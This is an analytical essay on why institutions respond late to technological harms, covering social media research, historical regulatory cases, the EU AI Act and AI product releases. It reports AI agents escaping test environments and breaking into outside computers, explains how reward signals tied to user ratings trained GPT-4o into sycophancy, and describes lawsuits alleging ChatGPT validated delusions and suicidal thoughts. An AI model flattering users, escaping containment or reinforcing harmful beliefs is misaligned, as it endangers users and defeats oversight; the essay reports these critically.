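Facebook's arrival at colleges gives some evidence about spillovers from other people's use, because whole communities gained access together and the survey included students who never joined. If spillovers did much of the damage, the effect should be larger there than in an experiment on individuals, but for depression it wasn't. Braghieri and colleagues found that severe depression rose by 0.07 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook in the 2018 experiment reduced depressed feelings by 0.09 standard deviations. They take this as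 a sign that most of the effect came from people's own use, but warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method.

Researchers could test for spillovers directly by assigning groups of friends together. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* is the protocol for such a trial, in which whole peer groups of young people will cut their screen use. Its premise is that results from assigning people individually may not predict what would happen if society as a whole cut back. Even this trial will not fully reproduce a society-wide reduction, because the participants' classmates and favourite celebrities will still be online.

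### Haidt and his critics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, objected in an essay for *Nature* the same year that most of the evidence was correlational, and that already distressed young people may use social media more. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has also questioned claims of large effects. In three experiments published in 2021, he and his colleagues found no reliable benefit from a short break from social media.

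The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Mountains of Evidence* separates whether social media caused the historical rise in teenage distress from whether it is a reasonably safe product for children today. After Babel accepts that social scientists are still debating the first question and argues that parents and legislators need an answer only to the second. That is a fair point about policy, but it retreats from the more dramatic claim that social media caused the rise, because a product can be unsafe for children without having caused a national decline in their mental health.

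Haidt's historical evidence is mainly that teenagers' mental health worsened at about the time they got smartphones. Many other things changed in those years, and one national trend can't separate their effects. Allcott and colleagues note that a measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large in that age group. They caution that this isn't Instagram's share of the decline, since five weeks without an app is very different from a whole generation growing up with it.

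Surveys of individuals are more plentiful but hard to interpret. After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* cites an analysis in which each extra hour a day on social media raised an adolescent's odds of depressive symptoms by 13%. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, counters that time on social media predicts basically nothing once researchers account for personality, family and school. But if social media makes teenagers more anxious or causes quarrels at home, adjusting for anxiety and family life hides part of its effect.

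Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to the participants in their experiment and compared the results with the experiment's. The surveys erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes made a benefit look like a harm, or the reverse. Such surveys therefore can't settle whether Haidt is right, whether or not they find a correlation. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two studies as evidence that the panic over social media doesn't hold up, but a sample of that size removes only chance errors, not the kind Allcott and colleagues found.

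### The trials of 2025 and 2026

The dispute has since moved to experiments in which people give up or cut back on social media. After Babel relies on two reviews of such trials, each covering more than 30 studies. Burnell and colleagues (2025) found that cutting back reduced symptoms of depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Lopes and colleagues (2026), a review that members of Haidt's research group helped write, found reductions of 0.21 and 0.27. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), a separate review of ten trials with 1,491 people, estimated a reduction in depression of 0.25 standard deviations after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

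But other reviews found little or no effect. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review in *Scientific Reports* that found that people who gave up social media completely felt neither better nor worse. Ferguson counts three reviews that found weak effects or none.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a weak effect. After Babel points out that school programmes to prevent depression achieve an effect size of about 0.21, and nobody calls them pointless. It also cites an estimate by Lopes and colleagues that halving heavy use among adolescents could prevent 8.7% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate holds only if the trials measured a real, lasting effect that works the same way in adolescents as in the college-age participants.

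The trials may overestimate the benefits of giving up social media. Participants know whether they have given it up, and those who volunteer for a "detox" may expect it to help. Small studies also tend to produce extreme results. Among the earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the largest effect, 0.47, came from a trial with 140 people. The average of seven experiments, weighted towards the more precise ones, was 0.11, and their own far larger study found about half that or less. Some of the gap could come from differences in participants' ages, the questions asked and the length of the trials, so the smaller trials weren't necessarily wrong.

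Four experiments tested a daily social media limit of 30 or 60 minutes on more than 870 young adults. In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports that the limits brought no benefit and that the vast majority of participants exceeded them. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026), the researchers were trying to repeat a 2018 study in which limits reduced loneliness, and also reduced depression among people who began with high levels of it. Unlike the earlier team, they registered their plans in advance, which left them less room to choose an analysis that gave the result they wanted.

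But when participants ignore a limit on their social media use, the study is a poor test of what would happen if they followed it. If a quarter of the group obeyed the limit and each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the group average would improve by only 0.05, which a study of this size would probably miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* adds that even those who cut back improved no more than people who carried on as usual. This is evidence against a benefit, but people who obey the limit differ from people who don't, so the comparison is no longer random.

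Motivation may explain some of the conflict. Dolan's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which a one-hour daily limit did reduce loneliness among young adults who already had symptoms of depression and anxiety. HealthDay's *Cutting Back On Social Media Could Ease Depression, Anxiety In Young Adults* (2026) covers a study of nearly 2,400 distressed Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media frequently. Symptoms eased among the 14% who became infrequent users, but nobody assigned them to cut back, and some may have gone online less because they were recovering.

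Time spent on social media may also be the wrong thing to measure. The University of British Columbia's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* describes a six-week study of 393 young Canadians who had some mental health symptoms. The researchers asked one group to quit social media and coached another on whom to follow and how to avoid comparing themselves with others. Both groups used social media less and compared themselves with others less often.

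Teenagers, who are the subject of most of the laws and lawsuits, rarely appear in these experiments. A Dutch team followed 479 people aged 14 to 18 for 100 days. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) reports that for almost 60% of them, heavier use went with a decline in at least two of three measures (well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends) and no improvement in the third. About 14% had mixed gains and losses. TikTok and YouTube generally went with worse outcomes, and WhatsApp and Snapchat more often with neutral or better ones. The team didn't control who used which apps, so some teenagers may have turned to TikTok because they were having a bad day. Still, if the differences are real, an average over all apps and all teenagers describes few teenagers well.

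### Proof that comes late

By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access to Facebook had a profile. The best study of how this affected them appeared in 2022. By then, Facebook had added the News Feed, moved to phones and changed its ranking many times, and many young people had left for Instagram and TikTok. When researchers need years to measure a product's effects, the company will usually have replaced the version they studied by the time they publish.

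The delay in getting stronger evidence helps the companies. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has repeatedly described the academic evidence as merely correlational. That was a reasonable description for most of Facebook's history, but his company was in a better position than anyone to run experiments that would have provided causal evidence. Rapid adoption also leaves researchers without a good comparison group, because once nearly every student has an account, the few who don't are unusual in other ways.

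The delay in finding clear evidence is also a reason to doubt that the harm is large. After two decades of research, the largest experiment found an average effect on adults of 0.06 standard deviations or less. If social media made the typical adult miserable within weeks, someone would have noticed by now. The longer researchers search, the more subgroups and outcomes they examine, and some will look alarming by chance. Users may also have learned to cope, which a study of new users in 2004 couldn't have captured. The experiments lasted weeks and mostly excluded children, so none of this rules out slower harm or serious harm to younger children.

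Social media is a much better example of a product released without knowledge or safeguards than of one that causes large average harm. The evidence for the first is the timing of events and Facebook's own records, from Myanmar to the 2018 ranking change, and it would hold even if social media had no effect on mood. The evidence on average harm points to a small effect for adults and remains unsettled for teenagers. It doesn't establish that social media has done more harm than good overall, and Braghieri and colleagues say their results don't imply this either.

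Facebook could have made a first estimate of its effect on students before it opened to the general public in September 2006. It was already admitting colleges in stages because its server capacity was limited and it wanted to seem exclusive. It could have chosen the order at random and surveyed students before and after their college joined.

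## Why do institutions respond late, and when have they been in time?

If Facebook had surveyed students in 2005 and found that its site was making some of them depressed, no law would have required it to change the site. Legislators would have had to hear about the finding, believe it, agree on a remedy and pass a law. Somebody would then have had to enforce the law and defend it against the company's lawyers. These steps take time, and people who profit from a product can delay most of them.

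### From the first injury to a working rule

The response to asbestos was slow at every stage. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 government investigators reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they had examined, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long exposure greatly raised the risk of lung cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of preparation. Manufacturers sued, and a court struck down most of the ban in 1991. In 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

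People often fail to notice a harm because it is slow, as with asbestos, or rare. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one victim, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people. Many companies reach that number only by selling the product.

Proving the cause takes longer, because sick people usually have other health problems too. Waiting doesn't guarantee an answer. Research on teenagers and social media is still uncertain after two decades of mass use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that Collingridge stressed the order in which knowledge and control arrive, while other scholars put more weight on uncertainty.

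Regulators also have decent reasons to wait before choosing a remedy. Margan notes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that many inventions fail, so writing rules for all of them would waste effort, and that rules written too early may be too strict or too loose. Other delays are harder to defend. Several agencies may each have authority over part of a product, as with self-driving cars, and spend months deciding who is in charge. An American agency then typically spends months or years drafting a rule before publishing it for comment and revising it.

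Margan describes firms that enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile and expand until they are "too big to ban," a strategy he associates with Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Their customers then lobby on their behalf. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, adds in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones.

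Collingridge's first problem, lack of information, mostly slows the early steps, and his second, investment in the technology, mostly slows the later ones. But either problem can slow any step. A company that keeps its research private delays proof of harm, and a legislator who doesn't understand a product can't choose a good remedy. Delay in proving harm also makes every later step harder. If the number of users grows by half each year, then after four years of argument about the evidence, about five times as many people will have a reason to oppose a ban.

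### The EU's AI Act

The European Union tried to legislate before AI had done much visible harm, instead of waiting for proof. In October 2020 national leaders asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* gives most of the dates in this table.

| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
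|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament agree on it | 32 |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine the makers of those models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 79 |
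| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices | 87 |

The EU drafted its AI Act early, when it had little information to work from. The proposal didn't define general-purpose models, which can do varied tasks such as writing essays and computer programs, so the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each had to add rules for them during the negotiations.

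The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, described two competing approaches less than two weeks before the deal. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use, while Parliament wanted the underlying models to meet requirements before anyone built them into a product. The Council's presidency proposed a compromise and a new AI Office inside the Commission to enforce it, and asked governments whether they could accept both. Negotiators were due to meet on 6 December.

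By then some European companies stood to lose from strict rules. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from AI companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, proposed codes of conduct in place of restrictive rules for these models. The codes would have carried no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also mentions lobbying by large technology companies, and by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for exemptions that would help Mistral. Mistral's founders started the company only in April 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the law, so a law passed within those two years would not have faced the company's opposition.

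The three governments didn't get their way. The final law contains binding duties and fines, although open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. It also presumes that a model needs the strictest oversight if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the presidency's draft.

### A law without an enforcer

Parts of the AI Act's implementation ran late. A code of practice to help companies comply was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. Governments had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would supervise most AI systems. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five of the 27 countries as having notified the Commission of their official contact points, and three more as awaiting final national decisions.

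Technical standards, which translate a general duty such as managing risk into steps an engineer can follow, were late too. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to start work in 2023, before the law was final, but they missed their 2025 deadline. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the late standards and late national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for most systems and by a year for AI inside products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun.

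Postponement was reasonable because, without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required. But people affected by automated decisions about jobs or school places will wait longer for protection. The EU passed the amendment in about nine months, compared with more than three years for the original law, so it can evidently move faster when a deadline is close and companies want the change.

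Since August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

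The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A regulator with the power to fine can therefore still have trouble detecting harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts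 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a confidential channel for company staff to report violations.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so legal experts doubted that it covered the incidents. The drafters had assumed that a model would begin to affect outsiders when a company released it. A Commission official took the view that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court disputes over the Act.

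The EU moved faster on AI-generated sexual images. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Victims could point to the picture that harmed them, so proving the cause didn't take a long study, and few companies wanted to defend the product in public.

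Legislators could save time by letting the Commission update a law without reopening it. Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog that Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. This would have reduced democratic control somewhat, though Parliament and the Council could still have objected to each change. In the final law, the Commission can add new uses only within areas already on the list.

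### Scientists who stopped

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg held off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied.

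About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. This fits Collingridge's advice, as listed by Genus and Stirling, to make a technology less sensitive to error. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

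The pause was possible because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product. Genentech, the first prominent company to build its business on the technique, opened in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The episode is good evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause, but because the feared epidemics never came, it does little to show that this one prevented a disaster. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

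### A reviewer who could say no

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Around 10,000 babies worldwide had severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs, before manufacturers began withdrawing it in late 1961.

An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under the law at the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the evidence of safety too thin and kept asking for more. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults and didn't know about the malformations in babies. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, but the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and 17 American children are known to have had thalidomide injuries.

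Because the company had to show that thalidomide was safe, Kelsey was able to protect people from a harm she hadn't predicted. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, it would have been sold until she succeeded. When sellers must provide evidence of safety before release, they can't earn money from a product until the research is done, so they have a reason to do it quickly.

Congress had been arguing over a stronger drug law for years. It passed one within three months of newspapers reporting Kelsey's story in July 1962, requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA's power to block drugs had limited the disaster in America, and visible harm abroad led Congress to strengthen that power.

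### An industry that wanted inspectors

Aircraft makers pressed for regulation in the 1920s because crashes frightened customers away. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the American government responsible for licensing pilots and checking that aircraft were fit to fly. Today a manufacturer can't sell a new model for passenger service until regulators have certified its design. Investigators independent of the manufacturer and the airline study each serious crash and publish what went wrong, so other companies can learn from it.

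Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that commercial flying killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation account for some of this nearly fortyfold improvement, so certification doesn't explain all of it. Aviation also has an advantage over most technologies, because a crash becomes public knowledge the same day and the airline loses money, so the victims' families don't bear all the losses.

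### A treaty with a substitute

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole. Later amendments required a near-total phase-out.

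A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed controls for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Joining became more attractive as others joined, as in an assurance game, because a country outside the treaty had fewer countries to trade CFCs with.

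Whether the treaty came in time depends on the standard. It came thirteen years after the warning, and CFCs last for decades in the air. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Without substitutes for CFCs, governments would have had to ask people to give up refrigerators and would probably have agreed much later.

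### How Boeing got past the inspectors

A system that has worked for decades can still fail when a company is in a hurry. In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The following July, American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing dropped its plan to design a new aircraft and decided to put new engines on the 737, a model from the 1960s.

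The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the original design, one faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training.

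The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA soon estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

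Competition alone can't explain the crashes, because Boeing and Airbus had competed for decades while flying became safer. Homeland Security Newswire blames the pressure to catch up with Airbus, and the timing is consistent with that. The pressure gave Boeing a reason to hide a problem, and the FAA's dependence on Boeing's staff made hiding it easier. The FAA still had the authority to ground the plane, and used it after China and many other countries had grounded theirs. It kept the plane out of service for 20 months.

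### When caution costs lives

Regulators can also do harm by being too strict. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and planned to close the rest. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared how German power plants ran after the closures with an estimate of how they would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and gas plants, along with imports, replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

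In the version of their study published in 2022, the economists estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. The result depends on how dangerous one thinks small amounts of pollution are and how much one values a life. Even so, they concluded that a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk of accidents to find the closures worthwhile. In Japan, officials have attributed one death to Fukushima's radiation, while more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

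Visible harm helped Congress pass a good drug law in 1962, but it can also mislead. Many people saw the explosions at Fukushima, but the Germans who died because coal plants ran longer can't be identified. Critics of the FDA make a similar complaint about patients who died waiting for a useful drug. An official who approves a harmful product may face its victims at a hearing, but people harmed by a delay rarely know that the delay harmed them.

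In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, competition, education and narrow laws. He also argues that policies built around the worst case prevent the best outcomes, and that trial and error teaches people things no regulator could have worked out in advance. His favourite example is the internet, which American governments mostly left alone in the 1990s.

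This approach works well if mistakes show up quickly, do limited damage and mainly hurt the people who chose to take the risk. A bad photo-editing app loses its customers and does little further harm. Asbestos met none of these conditions. Its victims fell ill decades later, many had little choice about breathing the dust, and compensation couldn't repair their lungs. Even an immediate ban on CFCs would have left the gases already in the air to do damage for decades.

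Thierer accepts restrictions where harm would be severe and irreversible, but somebody has to decide which technologies qualify early on, when information is scarcest. Genus and Stirling suggest, though, that avoiding big mistakes may require only knowledge of similar decisions, even when nobody yet understands the particular technology. Kelsey knew that new drugs sometimes injure people and that thalidomide had poor evidence behind it, though she didn't know what it did to a foetus.

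Some rules are easier to undo than others. The NIH started with strict precautions for recombinant DNA and began relaxing them in 1978, as experiments failed to turn up the dangers scientists had feared. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and has been dismantling its nuclear plants, so a later government couldn't simply switch them back on.

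## Have AI companies released systems before they were adequately checked?

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the company that wanted to sell it had to satisfy her first. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a model is ready. Experts haven't agreed on how much testing is enough, so it is easier to judge whether a company followed its own standards and how it responded when its staff had doubts.

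OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", with a warning that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the board had learned of the release from Twitter. Google's managers declared a "code red", and by early February both Google and Microsoft had announced their own chatbots. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

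Google's promotional material for its chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's chatbot, part of its search engine Bing, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after launching the chatbot, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Google opened Bard to the public that March, labeled as an experiment. Bloomberg reported in April that Google employees had tried Bard before it opened to the public, and that one had called it worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it.

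OpenAI was more patient with its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. Such a delay protects the public only if the developer's business partners also wait, and Microsoft did not. It disclosed after the release that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so the public had already been using a version of the model for five weeks.

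### How approval turned into flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts about themselves, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank about how OpenAI came to release an update it shouldn't have.

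OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and engineers choose how much each signal counts.

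The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Suppose a user asks about spending their savings on a weak business idea, and the model can either reply honestly or flatter them. The scores below are invented.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original signals | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from users' thumbs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
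| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If training favours honesty until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up more than a third of the total score, and flattery after that, two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to those ratings will together favour flattery. An engineer testing either change alone would find nothing wrong. OpenAI thinks something like this happened with its update, which combined several changes, including ones to the chatbot's memory and its use of fresh data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

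Thumbs-up ratings have the same flaw as the short tests that social media companies run on new features. They record how people feel when they read an answer, so they are unlikely to capture harm that appears later, such as someone losing their savings a year afterward.

### What the testers noticed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call."

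*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes a version of ChatGPT known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees said users preferred it and were more likely to come back to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, this team found HH too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style.

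The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters for judging what managers foresaw. They agree that people responsible for catching such problems had found one, and that usage figures outweighed their warning.

Collingridge's dilemma also does not fully excuse OpenAI, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for its models prohibited it. Yet none of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that might harm ordinary users by agreeing with them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones OpenAI wanted.

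OpenAI did act quickly once users complained. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. Facebook took much longer to cut the extra points it gave emoji reactions. But GPT-4o's users could see the flattery and were mocking it in public, while Facebook's users couldn't see how the company scored an angry-face reaction. The Decoder notes that the older version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, only less blatantly.

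OpenAI argues that it can't predict every problem and that real use helps reveal subtle ones. This is a fair defence of releasing in small steps, such as A/B tests, but it doesn't justify moving to the next step when the test measures only whether people like the product. The company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to sometimes have volunteers try models before launch.

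In both OpenAI's account and the reporting on HH, the pressure came from what users rewarded. Neither attributes the decision to a rival's deadline, so a company with no competitors could have made the same mistake.

### Chatbots in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI later that year and say ChatGPT encouraged him. He died two weeks before the GPT-4o update, so it can't have contributed. According to The Decoder, the parents accuse OpenAI of releasing the original GPT-4o in May 2024 despite concerns about flattery and safety.

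More cases followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. By December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, brought one of the newest after his 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Habib says Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023 and that the family never worried about it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that he believes the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

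Other suits concern violence against third parties. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely calling its products safe. They say it has rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and they describe the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper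 consent.

| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Court | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 coordinated cases over suicides, delusions and other harm | San Francisco Superior Court | Dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product |
| 37 cases over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Federal court, San Francisco | OpenAI wants the first seven heard in Canada |
| Cases over a shooting at Florida State University | Federal court, Florida | OpenAI asked again in November for dismissal |
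| Suits by nine states | State courts | Filed in June and October |

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are about what OpenAI did after release. Its systems flagged the alleged attacker's account for discussion of gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police, and she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that the company's safety team wanted to alert the police and that public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI told NPR that this was false (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right, the failure was in how the company handled a warning, and longer testing of the model wouldn't have prevented it.

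### OpenAI's defences

In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid teenagers from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. It also invoked Section 230, a law about users' posts, according to Lawler (2025) in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. That law fits a chatbot less well than it fits Facebook, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

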